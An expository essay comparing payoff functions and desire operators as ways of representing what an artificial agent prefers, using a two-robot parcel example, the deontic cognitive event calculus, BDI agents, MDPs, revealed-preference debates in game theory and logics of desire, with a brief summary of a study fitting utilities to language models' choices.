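# Payoffs and Desires as Representations of What an Artificial Agent Prefers

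## Two ways to record what an agent wants

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a robot or a program, that chooses between actions. To choose, it needs a record of which results are better, either for itself or for the people who deploy it. Designers usually record this as payoffs or desires. Payoffs are numbers that measure how good an action or an outcome is for an agent. A desire is an attitude towards a condition that the agent wants to hold. Payoffs come from decision theory and game theory, while desires come from the philosophy of action.

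To illustrate the difference, suppose two robots, r and s, work in the same building. At each of two moments, 1 and 2, each robot can either deliver a parcel or recharge its battery. Their payoffs are as follows.

| Robot | Action | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | deliver | 6 | 3 |
| r | recharge | 4 | 5 |
| s | deliver | 2 | 8 |
| s | recharge | 1 | 3 |

Each number in the table belongs to the robot that performs the action, at the moment it acts. Mathematically, the table is a payoff function, which takes an agent, an action type and a moment and returns a number. The desire listed beside the table, that the parcel be delivered, is a single one that either robot could hold.

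### What the numbers mean

The numbers represent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude, in which an agent that prefers A to B considers A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Robot r prefers delivering to recharging at moment 1 and recharging to delivering at moment 2. Robot s prefers delivering at both moments.

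Numbers can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent ranks B no lower than A and C no lower than B, but ranks A strictly above C. It will trade A for B, then B for C, then C plus a small sum for A, which leaves it with A again and less money. Completeness is more contentious. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which an agent might reasonably be unable to rank. An engineer who types a number into every cell of a table makes the preferences complete automatically, because any two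 numbers can be compared, and may thereby commit a robot to rankings she never considered.

A utility is a number that represents preferences of this kind. It need not measure pleasure or money. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of teaching notes on decision theory, the utility of an outcome measures how much the agent wants it to happen, whatever the agent's motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, game theorists use "payoff" for the number that a player's utility function assigns to an outcome.

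Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what such numbers describe. Many economists follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 defined utility as whatever an agent's choices consistently tend to make more probable. His definition applies equally well to a bee, a firm or a person, and to a robot without any assumption about its inner life. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains a choice and is therefore distinct from it. For an artificial agent, the two views correspond to two real situations. In the first, an observer watches r and writes down the table as a summary of what r does. In the second, r's program reads the table and acts on it.

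How much information the numbers contain depends on the scale. Ordinal numbers represent only order. If an agent prefers bundle a to b and b to c, an ordinal utility function can assign them 3, 2 and 1, but the game theory entry points out that 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 would work just as well. If r's four payoffs are ordinal, they only rank its options: deliver at moment 1, then recharge at moment 2, then recharge at moment 1, then deliver at moment 2. Squaring every payoff, which gives 36, 25, 16 and 9, would leave that ranking unchanged.

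Cardinal numbers also convey the relative size of the gaps. For a long time economists doubted that anyone could measure such gaps, since a choice of tea over coffee reveals the order of the two and not the distance between them. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to do it with lotteries. Take r's best outcome, delivering at moment 1, and its worst, delivering at moment 2, and offer r a gamble between them. Then vary the odds until r is indifferent between the gamble and the certainty of recharging at moment 1. If the payoffs 6, 4 and 3 are cardinal, r should be indifferent when its chance of the best outcome is one third, because

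⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 3 = 4.

The squared numbers keep the same order but fail this test, because they change what r does under risk. The same gamble would be worth ⅓ × 36 + ⅔ × 9 = 18, more than the 16 for recharging, so r would take it.

Some changes do no harm even here. Multiply each of r's payoffs by 10 and subtract 20, so that 6, 4 and 3 become 40, 20 and 10, and the gamble still comes out exactly equal to recharging. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, then so does any u′ of the form

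u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0,

and von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that no other function does so by way of expected utility. The choice of zero and the choice of unit are conventions, and everything else is fixed. Temperature behaves the same way. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the comparison, 10 degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68, so "twice as hot" on one scale is not twice as hot on the other. Nor is delivering at moment 1 "twice as good" for r as delivering at moment 2, although 6 is twice 3. It does make sense to claim that the gap between r's 3 and its 5 is twice the gap between its 5 and its 6.

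The theorem behind this measurement assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. It also assumes, among other things, that no outcome is so good or so bad that gambles involving it cannot be balanced against anything else. If an agent ranks an outcome between two others but treats no lottery between those two as equal to it, the method gives no number for that outcome.

The construction also fixes each agent's scale separately and provides no way to compare two agents' scales. If all of s's payoffs are multiplied by ten, s makes exactly the same choices as before, including between lotteries, but its payoff for delivering at moment 1 rises from 2 to 20, while r's stays at 6. The table alone therefore cannot settle which robot would gain more from delivering first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two travellers who rank three holidays identically,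 though one finds the best of them a dream come true and the other finds it merely the least bad. An engineer can make the payoffs comparable by stipulating a common unit, such as pence earned for the firm, though the comparison then depends on how accurately she records those earnings.

### Desires, goals and intentions

A desire is for some condition to hold. On most theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), even a desire for a thing is a desire for a state of affairs. Someone who wants tea wants to drink some, and owning a cup that she never drinks would not satisfy her. Philosophers often distinguish desires from beliefs by what should change when they don't match the world. Suppose a parcel is still on the shelf. If r believes that someone has delivered it, r should revise the belief, but if r desires its delivery, someone should move the parcel.

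Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a desire. Some tie desire to pleasure and others to the appearance of goodness, and a robot might have neither. The most widely held theory is easier for a machine to satisfy. In its more careful version, to desire that p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring p about. A robot fits that description if it heads for the lift when it believes the lift leads to the addressee, and for the stairs when it believes the lift is broken. Critics think the theory counts too many dispositions as desires. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault may become disposed to serve that way without wanting the fault. The theory is still good enough for design purposes, and a logician can write a desire by placing a desire operator, D, in front of the desired condition.

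A desire can also be intrinsic, meaning that the agent wants something for its own sake, or instrumental, meaning that the agent wants it as a means to something else. If r wants a full battery only so that it can keep delivering parcels, its desire to recharge is instrumental and should disappear if r learns that there are no parcels left.

*Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a goal as a proposition that the agent wants to be true. Achievement goals have to be true in some final state, and maintenance goals have to be true in every state along the way. A robot might have the achievement goal that Sam gets a cup of coffee and the maintenance goal that it hurts nobody. The textbook contrasts goals with richer preferences, which involve trade-offs. For example, Sam may put up with more mess in the kitchen if the coffee is exceptionally good. A goal alone can't represent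 these degrees of mess and quality.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a distinct attitude, irreducible to beliefs and desires. A desire may influence what an agent does, but an intention commits the agent to a course of action: it controls what the agent does, resists reconsideration and shapes later planning. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) illustrates this with someone who wants, in autumn, to see Paris. Her wish becomes a plan to go in spring, and over the following months she picks a weekend, then the train over the plane, then the seven o'clock train. She drops the plan only if she learns that it is impossible or if she has already made the trip.

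Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned the idea into a chain of definitions, which Meyer and colleagues give in a slightly simplified form. An agent has an achievement goal that φ if it prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is now false. The goal is persistent if the agent will keep it until it believes that φ is true or never will be. The agent intends φ if it has the persistent goal and also believes that it can achieve φ by an action of its own. This reduces intention to other attitudes, which Bratman would not have welcomed. Under these definitions, robot r can have the persistent goal that the parcel be delivered while fully expecting s to do the work. The description of what r wants has to mention r itself only when r intends the delivery.

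### The same parcel in both records

At moment 1 both robots do better by delivering, r by 6 to 4 and s by 2 to 1, but there is only one parcel. The table doesn't reflect this, because each cell gives the payoff for one robot's action regardless of what the other robot does. If both set out, r's payoff is still 6 and s's is still 2. The desire, by contrast, is satisfied once s has delivered the parcel, and it then gives r no further reason to make the journey. A clerk who carried the parcel upstairs would also satisfy the desire, whereas the table covers only the robots' actions.

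At moment 2, the desire leaves out information that the payoffs record. r gets 3 for delivering and 5 for recharging, while s gets 8 for delivering and 3 for recharging. Someone who knew only the desire could not tell that r now does better by recharging, or that s gets far more from a late delivery than from an early one. The desire "that the parcel be delivered" does not specify who delivers it or when, so delivery by r at moment 1 and delivery by s at moment 2 satisfy it equally well.

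A designer can fix some of this by writing a more exact condition, such as that s deliver the parcel at moment 2, and by adding columns to the table for the case in which the parcel has already arrived. Amounts are harder to express in a condition, since a condition either holds or fails. Philosophers commonly allow that desires have strengths, and the notes on rational choice go further by attaching utilities directly to propositions, which makes a list of desires more like a payoff table. A bare list of desires doesn't contain these numbers, so a designer who wants them has to get them from another source.

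### The designs that use them

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents typically record what they want as conditions. A BDI agent is a program with separate stores for its beliefs about the world, its desires (what it would like to be the case) and its intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). It takes in new events, works out which options they open up, commits to some of them, carries out the next step of a plan and drops any intention that it has fulfilled or now believes to be impossible. Intentions have their own store because, as Bratman argued, an agent with little time cannot recompute the best course of action at every moment, so it settles some matters in advance and leaves them settled. A BDI version of r would start from the desire for delivery, form the intention to take the parcel up by lift, and stop thinking about the stairs unless the lift failed. Work on BDI agents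 also makes use of numbers. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) set out to combine symbolic reasoning of this kind with the quantitative methods of decision theory.

A Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over a series of steps, uses numbers to represent what an agent wants. Its designer specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a numeric reward for what happens at each step. For r, a state might combine its battery level with the parcel's location, and the action "deliver" might succeed nine times in ten. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the usual aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward. To find it, the agent multiplies rewards by probabilities and adds the results, so ordinal numbers are not enough. An MDP has no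 separate component for the condition that the parcel be delivered. The designer can include that condition in the description of a state and assign a reward for reaching it, but the policy depends on the reward.

Which record suits which task? What happens to an agent's choices when its payoffs change, as r's do between moment 1 and moment 2, when recharging comes to have a higher payoff than delivering? And when can a designer use payoffs or desires without keeping the two consistent?

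## Payoffs as numbers for an agent, an action and a moment

The payoff table for the two robots has the same form as a function in a logic that Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute designed for reasoning about artificial agents. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides, give it in one line:

payoff : Agent × ActionType × Moment → Numeric

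In this notation, the robots' table gives payoff(r, deliver, 1) = 6 and payoff(s, deliver, 2) = 8.

The logic is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC*), where "deontic" refers to obligation and "cognitive" to states such as belief and knowledge. In *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context*, Vacura (2020) treats the number as an evaluation of an action of the given type, performed by the given agent at the given time. The agent in the function's first slot is therefore the performer, and there is no separate slot for an evaluator, a beneficiary or the time of evaluation. Vacura adds that the payoff of an action can differ from one time to another, and between two agents who perform it at the same time, as it does for r and s.

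### The calculus around the function

DCEC* extends the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 to represent events and their effects. Its central notion is the fluent, meaning anything whose value can change over time. Usually a fluent is a proposition, such as that the parcel is upstairs. Suppose that r delivers at moment 1 and that this puts the parcel upstairs:

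happens(action(r, deliver), 1)

initiates(action(r, deliver), upstairs, 1)

If nothing moves the parcel again before moment 2, then holds(upstairs, 2) follows. If a clerk carries it back down before then, the calculus represents this as clipped(1, upstairs, 2), and holds(upstairs, 2) no longer follows.

The expression action(r, deliver) combines an agent with an action type to give a particular action. The payoff function takes the agent and the action type as separate arguments, so a designer can assign a payoff to a delivery by r at moment 2 without asserting that r ever makes one.

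RAIR Lab's web page on the logic, *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus DCEC*, explains why the event calculus alone can't handle belief. In an ordinary logic of this kind, two expressions that refer to the same thing can always replace each other. Suppose the parcel for room 12 is also Sam's birthday present. If r believes that the parcel for room 12 is on the shelf, the logic would imply that r believes Sam's birthday present is on the shelf, which may be false, since r may know nothing about a birthday. DCEC* therefore adds special operators for belief, knowledge, intention, obligation and desire. The payoff function belongs to the ordinary part of the logic, so a delivery has the same payoff whether the designer describes the parcel by its room number or as a birthday present.

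Because payoffs sit alongside fluents, a designer can make one depend on the other. The robots' table had no column for the case in which the parcel has already arrived, and two axioms supply it:

holds(upstairs, 2) → payoff(r, deliver, 2) = 0

¬holds(upstairs, 2) → payoff(r, deliver, 2) = 3

These work well as long as r is only uncertain about what s will do, but they help less if r knows that s will stay downstairs and wants to work out what would have happened otherwise. The arrow is a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. If the parcel is not upstairs at moment 2, the statement "if the parcel is upstairs, r's payoff for delivering is 1,000" is true whatever the payoff would have been. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) acknowledge this limit in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*. Their architecture includes a more expressive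 version of the calculus, with conditionals that can state what would have happened if something had been different.

### Choosing the highest payoff now

The simplest decision rule tells an agent to perform the available action with the highest payoff now. Under this rule r delivers at moment 1 and recharges at moment 2, while s delivers both times. In the vocabulary of the calculus, the rule would read:

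If payoff(a, α, t) > payoff(a, β, t) for every other action type β available to a at t, then a intends at t to perform α at t.

DCEC* doesn't contain this rule. The 2019 slides list fifteen rules of inference, covering perception, knowledge, belief, communication, obligation and intention, and none involves payoffs. Obligations affect an agent's actions more directly. If an agent believes that a condition holds and that the condition obliges it to act, and the obligation really applies, one of the rules lets a reasoner infer that the agent knows it intends the action. A payoff has no such effect until a designer writes an axiom that gives it one. The designer also has to supply the symbol ">" for comparing numbers and a way to express that an action is available, because the published list of functions has neither.

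She must decide, too, whether the rule should use the true payoffs or the payoffs that the agent believes it has. If r has not yet heard that its battery is failing, its true payoff for recharging may be 9 while r still believes it is 4. A robot can act only on information it has, so the comparison belongs inside the belief operator:

B(r, 1, payoff(r, deliver, 1) > payoff(r, recharge, 1))

The rule only compares one agent's payoffs at one moment, so ordinal payoffs are enough, and they need not be on the same scale from one moment to the next. The result type "Numeric" doesn't specify a scale either. If the designer later wants r to give up a little now in exchange for more at moment 2, she will need payoffs that are comparable across moments, which the function doesn't guarantee.

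### The function's publication history

The function appears in the syntax listing of the akratic robots paper from May 2014, and unchanged in a listing dated 2019 in the slides. Vacura reprints it in 2020 and refers readers to the group's 2013 formal specification and its 2014 paper on nuclear deterrence for the full syntax. However, the calculus has several dialects, and some listings of its syntax seem to omit the function. Other symbols also vary between versions. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues mention in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* that some dialects have an operator for perception, but that the reasoning program they used did without it. The payoff function would be even easier to leave out, since no rule of inference depends on it.

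*Nuclear deterrence and the logic of deliberative mindreading* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) models an interaction between idealised representatives of the United States, Israel, Iran and Russia. Its introduction presents prediction as a matter of reasoning about the agents' beliefs. The introduction mentions no payoff function and doesn't weigh payoffs against desires, although deterrence seems a natural place to use payoffs. Bringsjord and colleagues consider game theory an inadequate basis for such modelling, partly because the relevant beliefs can be nested five deep or more. They build four increasingly detailed models. In the first two, only the values of some parameters can vary, while later ones include "mindreading", or reasoning about what other agents believe. The paper then sketches a proof that, under certain assumptions, severe American sanctions would not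 deter Iran from working towards a massive first-strike capability against Israel. Deterrence can fail, for example, if Iran has irrational beliefs.

There is no known worked example of the group using the function. Its other examples rely on attitudes. In the group's simulation of the mirror test for self-consciousness, a robot named Cogito sees in a mirror that it has a red splotch on its forehead. It doesn't want the splotch, and it knows that wiping its forehead would remove it. The final step uses a planning axiom, under which a robot that intends that a fluent not hold, and knows that one of its actions would end that fluent, intends to perform that action. This is enough when there is only one way to remove the splotch. If Cogito knew two ways, such as wiping with a hand and wiping with a cloth, the axiom as written would make it intend both, whereas a payoff for each would let it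 choose between them.

The group also defines akrasia, or weakness of will, without numbers. In the 2014 paper's informal definition, a robot is akratic if, among other things, it believes that it ought to do one thing, desires to do another that rules out the first, and acts on the desire because the desire overrides the belief. The definition gives no measure of how strong the belief or the desire is. The group describes the overriding as a purely mechanical structure and admits that it can't capture the surge of emotion that accompanies it in people.

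The clearest worked example comes from outside the group. Vacura adapted DCEC* into an ontology, a structured vocabulary that programs can use to exchange and reason about information, and tried it on an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle reaches a crossroads with a pedestrian standing in the road ahead. Going straight has a payoff of 100 because it is the shortest route to the destination, while turning right has 60 and stopping has 40. The simple decision rule would send the vehicle straight into the pedestrian. In Vacura's design, a separate component compares each action and its resulting scene with laws, traffic rules and ethical principles, and it classifies going straight as prohibited. If the vehicle then chose the permitted action with the highest payoff, it would turn right. Vacura doesn't include this rule in the ontology and leaves the application to resolve conflicts between what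 an agent wants and what it may do.

### Payoffs for actions and payoffs for outcomes

Vacura gives a reason for rating stopping below turning right. Turning right causes a short delay that the vehicle can estimate, while nobody can predict precisely how long it would have to wait if it stopped. The 40 therefore combines a judgment about how bad delays are with a guess about how long this one will last. Decision theorists usually keep these apart. They assign numbers to outcomes and calculate the value of an action from the outcomes it might have:

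value of α = Σ P(o | α) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here P(o | α) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs α, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose that stopping leads either to a short wait, with a utility of 80, or to a long one, with a utility of 20. If the chance of a short wait is one third, stopping is worth

⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 20 = 40,

which is the number in the example. Now suppose the pedestrian signals that she is about to move, and the chance of a short wait rises to five sixths. The value of stopping becomes

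⅚ × 80 + ⅙ × 20 = 70,

and the vehicle should now wait instead of turning right. With utilities for outcomes, the new information changes a probability, and the calculation takes care of the rest. A vehicle that had only the 40 would need someone, or some other part of its program, to replace the number.

Payoffs for actions do make choosing simpler, because the vehicle can look up three numbers and compare them without a list of possible outcomes or any probabilities. For a robot that faces the same few situations every day, an engineer could calculate the payoffs once and store them. The stored payoffs remain correct as long as the probabilities used to calculate them do.

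Other agents' choices create a similar difficulty. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, Adam and Eve, each choose between cooperating (Dove) and not cooperating (Hawk). Adam's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

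The three-argument function needs a single number for Adam playing Hawk, but the game has two: 4 if Eve plays Dove and 2 if she plays Hawk. He can average them if he has a probability p that Eve plays Dove. Hawk is then worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and Dove is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Hawk is worth exactly 1 more whatever Adam believes about Eve, so the function could represent his ranking in this game with one fixed pair of numbers. In most games the ranking depends on p, so a fixed pair could misrepresent it if Adam changed his mind about Eve.

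### Fitting any behaviour

Payoffs for actions are also open to the objection that they can make any behaviour look rational. Given a complete record of what r did, however erratic, we can assign a payoff of 1 to the action r performed at each moment and 0 to all the others. According to these payoffs, r always did what was best for it, even if it chose by tossing a coin. Later behaviour can't refute them either, because the payoffs for each new moment have yet to be assigned.

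Even a victim of the money pump passes the test. If payoffs attach to actions at moments, each of its trades simply had the higher payoff at the time. Utilities for outcomes don't allow this. To explain the whole cycle, from A to B to C and back to A with less money, they would have to satisfy

u(A with less money) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(A),

which is impossible if the agent prefers to keep its money. Utilities for outcomes can catch the inconsistency because the same outcome, A, appears in more than one choice.

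Defenders of action payoffs can reply that some agents care about how a result comes about. Suppose r has promised Sam that it will deliver the parcel personally. If s brings it instead, the parcel arrives at the same place and time, but r has broken its promise. A utility that depends only on where the parcel ends up is the same in both cases, whereas an action payoff can be higher when r makes the delivery. The same issue arises with honesty, since a robot that sells insurance might make the same sale by describing the policy truthfully or falsely.

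A supporter of outcome payoffs can accommodate the promise by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "parcel upstairs, brought by r as promised" and "parcel upstairs, brought by s" are different outcomes with different utilities. But this weakens the original objection. If an outcome can include any detail of how and when it came about, no outcome occurs twice, and an observer can again assign a 1 to whatever happened. Both kinds of payoff can therefore fit any behaviour unless someone restricts which differences can matter. Attaching numbers to outcomes does this only if the outcomes are described fairly coarsely.

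Game theorists have a partial remedy. Ken Binmore, whose views Lehtinen examines, separates modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling includes specifying the players' payoffs, which should reflect everything that motivates them, such as the sympathy and commitment that Amartya Sen discussed. In the analysis, the theorist derives what the players will do and may not change the payoffs. The same rule helps with robots, because the objection applies only to payoffs that someone fills in after seeing the behaviour. Suppose an engineer writes on Monday that r's payoffs at moment 2 will be 3 for delivering and 5 for recharging. If r delivers at moment 2 on Tuesday, either the payoffs were wrong or r didn't choose the best action.

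Even if the engineer writes the payoffs in advance, she can't use them to predict what r will do at moments the table doesn't cover unless she assumes some connection between its cells. She might assume that r's payoff for recharging depends only on its battery level, so that two moments with the same level must have the same payoff. If r then recharges at 20 per cent in the morning but ignores the charger at 20 per cent in the afternoon, with everything else unchanged, she has reason to doubt the assumption. An account of r's behaviour that can be wrong in this way also helps her predict what r will do next week.

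### Do choices define payoffs?

Besides asking theorists to settle the payoffs first, Binmore holds that players' choices define their payoffs. To fill in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorist asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If he would choose Hawk, the theorist gives him a larger payoff for playing Hawk against Dove than for playing Dove against Dove. The theorist then asks the same question about Eve choosing Hawk. Binmore considers it nonsense to say that Adam chooses Hawk *because* its payoff is greater, since the payoff is greater only because he would choose it. He calls this mistake the causal utility fallacy. Under his definition, it is a tautology that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma plays Hawk, so anyone who plays Dove must have been in a different game.

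Lehtinen agrees that utility gives nobody a reason to act, that players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should play Hawk, and that if someone plays Dove, the payoffs can't have fully described what motivated them. But he denies that the choices players make in a game could define their payoffs in that game. If the theory is right, an observer sees only the equilibrium, in which both players choose Hawk, so their play can't establish how they rank the other three outcomes. The players also never choose between outcomes, because Adam chooses only Hawk or Dove and the outcome depends on Eve's choice too. The game is a dilemma because both players prefer the outcome where both play Dove to the one where both play Hawk, but nothing they do in the game reveals that preference.

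Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve's choice, which seems to avoid this problem by turning the game into a decision for one person. Lehtinen objects that this changes the game, since the real Adam doesn't know what Eve will do. He argues that if theorists may consider choices the players never face, they must also consider a choice between both playing Dove and both playing Hawk, in which the players would choose Dove. He concludes that payoffs represent preferences, and that choices outside the game might help someone discover those preferences but don't define them.

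This argument succeeds against the idea that play in a game defines the payoffs of that same game. It is less decisive against a theorist who collects choices elsewhere and treats the payoffs only as a summary of them. The remaining dispute is whether a choice can be a mistake by the agent's own standards, and this matters in practice for robots. Suppose r's program contains the payoffs 3 for delivering and 5 for recharging at moment 2, but a faulty cable makes it deliver. If r's choices define its payoffs, then delivering had the higher payoff and nothing went wrong. An engineer who found the faulty cable would say that r failed to do what it preferred, and she would repair the cable. She can say this because she can compare the payoffs in the program with r's behaviour.

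She doesn't have to believe that r has a mind. Vacura uses terms such as "desire" and "belief" throughout, and regards an instrumental view of an artificial agent's mental states as sufficient. On this view, the terms are useful for describing and predicting behaviour whether or not the agent has genuine mental states. The stored payoffs are a state of the program, which can cause behaviour or fail to without being a feeling or a judgment.

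### Where the numbers come from

Model builders choose most of the payoffs in the literature themselves. Vacura chose 100, 60 and 40 to illustrate the crossroads and notes that a real situation might call for other values. According to Lehtinen, game theorists also usually postulate payoffs instead of measuring anyone's preferences. He quotes Ariel Rubinstein's view that deciding what belongs in a model takes "intuition, common sense and empirical data". Binmore concedes that his interpretation makes it very hard to know which payoffs would represent a given real situation.

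A designer who writes the payoffs knows what she intended, but it is hard for her to foresee every case, and anything she leaves out will also be missing from the agent's preferences. If Vacura's vehicle had lacked the component that prohibits hitting pedestrians, the payoff of 100 for going straight would still have reflected the length of the route accurately, but it would have directed the vehicle to go straight even into a pedestrian.

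The alternative is to estimate payoffs from choices. Suppose an observer watches r choose between two actions at a hundred moments. If every moment has its own payoffs, she can't use those choices to predict the next one. She can estimate the payoffs if she assumes that the same options keep the same values from one choice to the next. To learn how r's payoffs change over time, she would have to make the moment part of the option, for instance by offering r a choice between a delivery now and a delivery tomorrow, and repeat the offer often enough to see a pattern.

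Real agents don't always choose the same way twice, so statisticians usually estimate probabilities of choice. One common model gives every option a utility and supposes that the probability of choosing x over y depends on the gap between them:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. Each gap is then 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and the model predicts that the agent will choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. One set of utilities can summarise all three comparisons if the observed figure is close to 88 per cent, but not if the agent usually chooses C over A. The test becomes stricter as the number of options grows. With twenty options, twenty utilities must fit 190 pairs.

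Mazeika and colleagues applied this general idea to large language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Developers don't normally give such models a table of payoffs. The researchers wanted to know whether models merely repeat opinions from their training data or have coherent values that influence their decisions. They fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of options across a wide range of scenarios, to see whether a consistent utility function could organise each model's stated preferences. They also tested whether the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (the expected utility property). They report that preferences appear to become more coherent as models become more capable.

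The finding gives some support to describing capable language models with payoffs, since a few numbers would not automatically fit many comparisons well. It doesn't settle whether anything inside the model corresponds to the numbers. The dispute between Binmore and Lehtinen is harder to resolve here, because there is no stored table to compare with the behaviour. A consistent set of utilities could just summarise a consistent habit of answering questions. *Utility Engineering* goes further and concludes that these are emergent value systems, and that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it as it becomes more autonomous. That conclusion depends on the same utilities predicting both how a model answers when asked to compare two descriptions and what it does when it acts, for example when it spends a budget or assigns work to other programs.

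The answers may also depend on how the question is asked. Suppose a model has no preference between two outcomes but picks whichever comes first 80 per cent of the time. If the researcher always lists A before B, the model will appear to have a strong preference for A. If the researcher asks in both orders, the model will pick A 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 20 per cent when it comes second. Averaging these gives 50 per cent, which removes the false preference. But the average does not distinguish this model from one that answers at random in either order, so the researcher should also report the result for each order. The researcher can test for effects of wording by entering two descriptions of the same delivery as separate options, such as "the parcel arrives an hour late" and "the parcel arrives at three instead of two". These should receive the same utility, and a large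 gap would mean that the utilities partly reflect the wording.

The study appeared in February 2025 and does not cover models released since. If coherence rises with capability, a utility function should fit newer models' preferences better than those of the models it examined. Researchers can test this by giving current models the same comparisons, in both orders and in more than one wording.

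## Desires as conditions an agent wants to hold

A logician writes "agent a at time t desires that φ" as D(a, t, φ), where φ is a sentence that can be true or false. The deontic cognitive event calculus, which supplied the payoff function, has a desire operator too, but it restricts what φ can be. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give the form

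D(a, t, holds(f, t′)),

where f is a fluent and t′ is a moment. For robot r and the parcel, this might be

D(r, 1, holds(upstairs, 2)),

meaning that at moment 1 r desires that the parcel be upstairs at moment 2.

The desire operator takes the time at which the agent wants the condition, and the condition has its own time, which can be earlier or later. For example, D(r, 2, holds(upstairs, 1)) represents r's wish at moment 2 that the parcel had been upstairs at moment 1. The formula is grammatical, although r can do nothing to fulfill the wish. The payoff function has only one slot for time, so it can't distinguish the two moments.

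The operator also has one place for an agent, the one that has the desire. Other agents can appear inside the fluent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley threatens people on a track, and they use a fluent dead(P) that takes a person as its argument. A designer could define a fluent deliveredBy in the same way and write

D(r, 1, holds(deliveredBy(s), 2)),

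so that r wants s to have done the work.

The desire operator accepts only formulas of the form holds(f, t′), which makes some desires hard to write. The belief and intention operators accept any formula, and the obligation operator accepts an action by a named agent, who need not be the one under the obligation. If r wants Sam to believe that the parcel has arrived, the designer has to invent a fluent such as informed(Sam) and write an axiom that connects it to Sam's beliefs. Even a desire that the corridor not be blocked needs its own fluent, such as clear.

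Very little follows from a desire in this calculus as it stands. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hold that an operator gets its meaning from the rules for proving things with it, and they reject the more common approach of interpreting operators through possible worlds. But their inference rules include none for the desire operator D. If r desires that the parcel be upstairs at moment 2, a reasoner can't even conclude that r doesn't also desire it to be downstairs then. A designer who wants such conclusions has to add rules, and the best-developed proposals come from logicians who start with a ranking of possible situations.

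### No instance among the worst

Suppose r cares where the parcel will be at moment 2 and whether its own battery will be full then. At moment 1, it ranks the four combinations as follows.

| Rank | Parcel | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | upstairs | full |
| 2 | upstairs | low |
| 3 | downstairs | full |
| 4 (worst) | downstairs | low |

According to *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021), an agent desires φ if φ is false in all the least desirable situations it envisages. An agent envisages whatever is compatible with its knowledge. The parcel is upstairs at ranks 1 and 2, and the battery is full at ranks 1 and 3. None of these ranks is the worst, so r desires that the parcel be upstairs and also desires that the battery be full. The idea is that an agent feels no attraction to the least desirable situations, and that to desire φ is to feel some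 attraction to every situation in which φ is true.

This definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose r desires φ, and take any other condition ψ.

1. No situation in which φ is true is among the worst.
2. Every situation in which φ and ψ are both true is a situation in which φ is true.
3. Therefore no situation in which φ and ψ are both true is among the worst, and r desires φ-and-ψ.

Since ψ can be anything, r desires that the parcel be upstairs and r's battery be low, although r would much rather have a full battery. Belief is different, since someone can believe that it is raining without believing that it is raining and the shops are shut.

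Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, accept this consequence and defend it with an example. If an agent would be satisfied with a cup of coffee or a cup of tea, it should be satisfied with a cup of coffee. They use "desiring" something to mean finding it satisfactory or having a taste for it, which an agent can do without making it a goal. In this sense, r does desire the parcel upstairs with a low battery, because r finds that outcome better than nothing. Lorini points out that logicians know the same pattern from permission. On one reading, permitting φ means permitting every instance of it, so a sign that permits parking in the yard also permits parking there in a red car.

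The same reading explains how desires accumulate. According to *The Strength of Desires*, each new belief tends to reduce the number of ways the world might be, while each new desire tends to increase the number of situations the agent would find satisfactory. On this account, an agent that desires coffee and also desires tea has a desire for coffee-or-tea.

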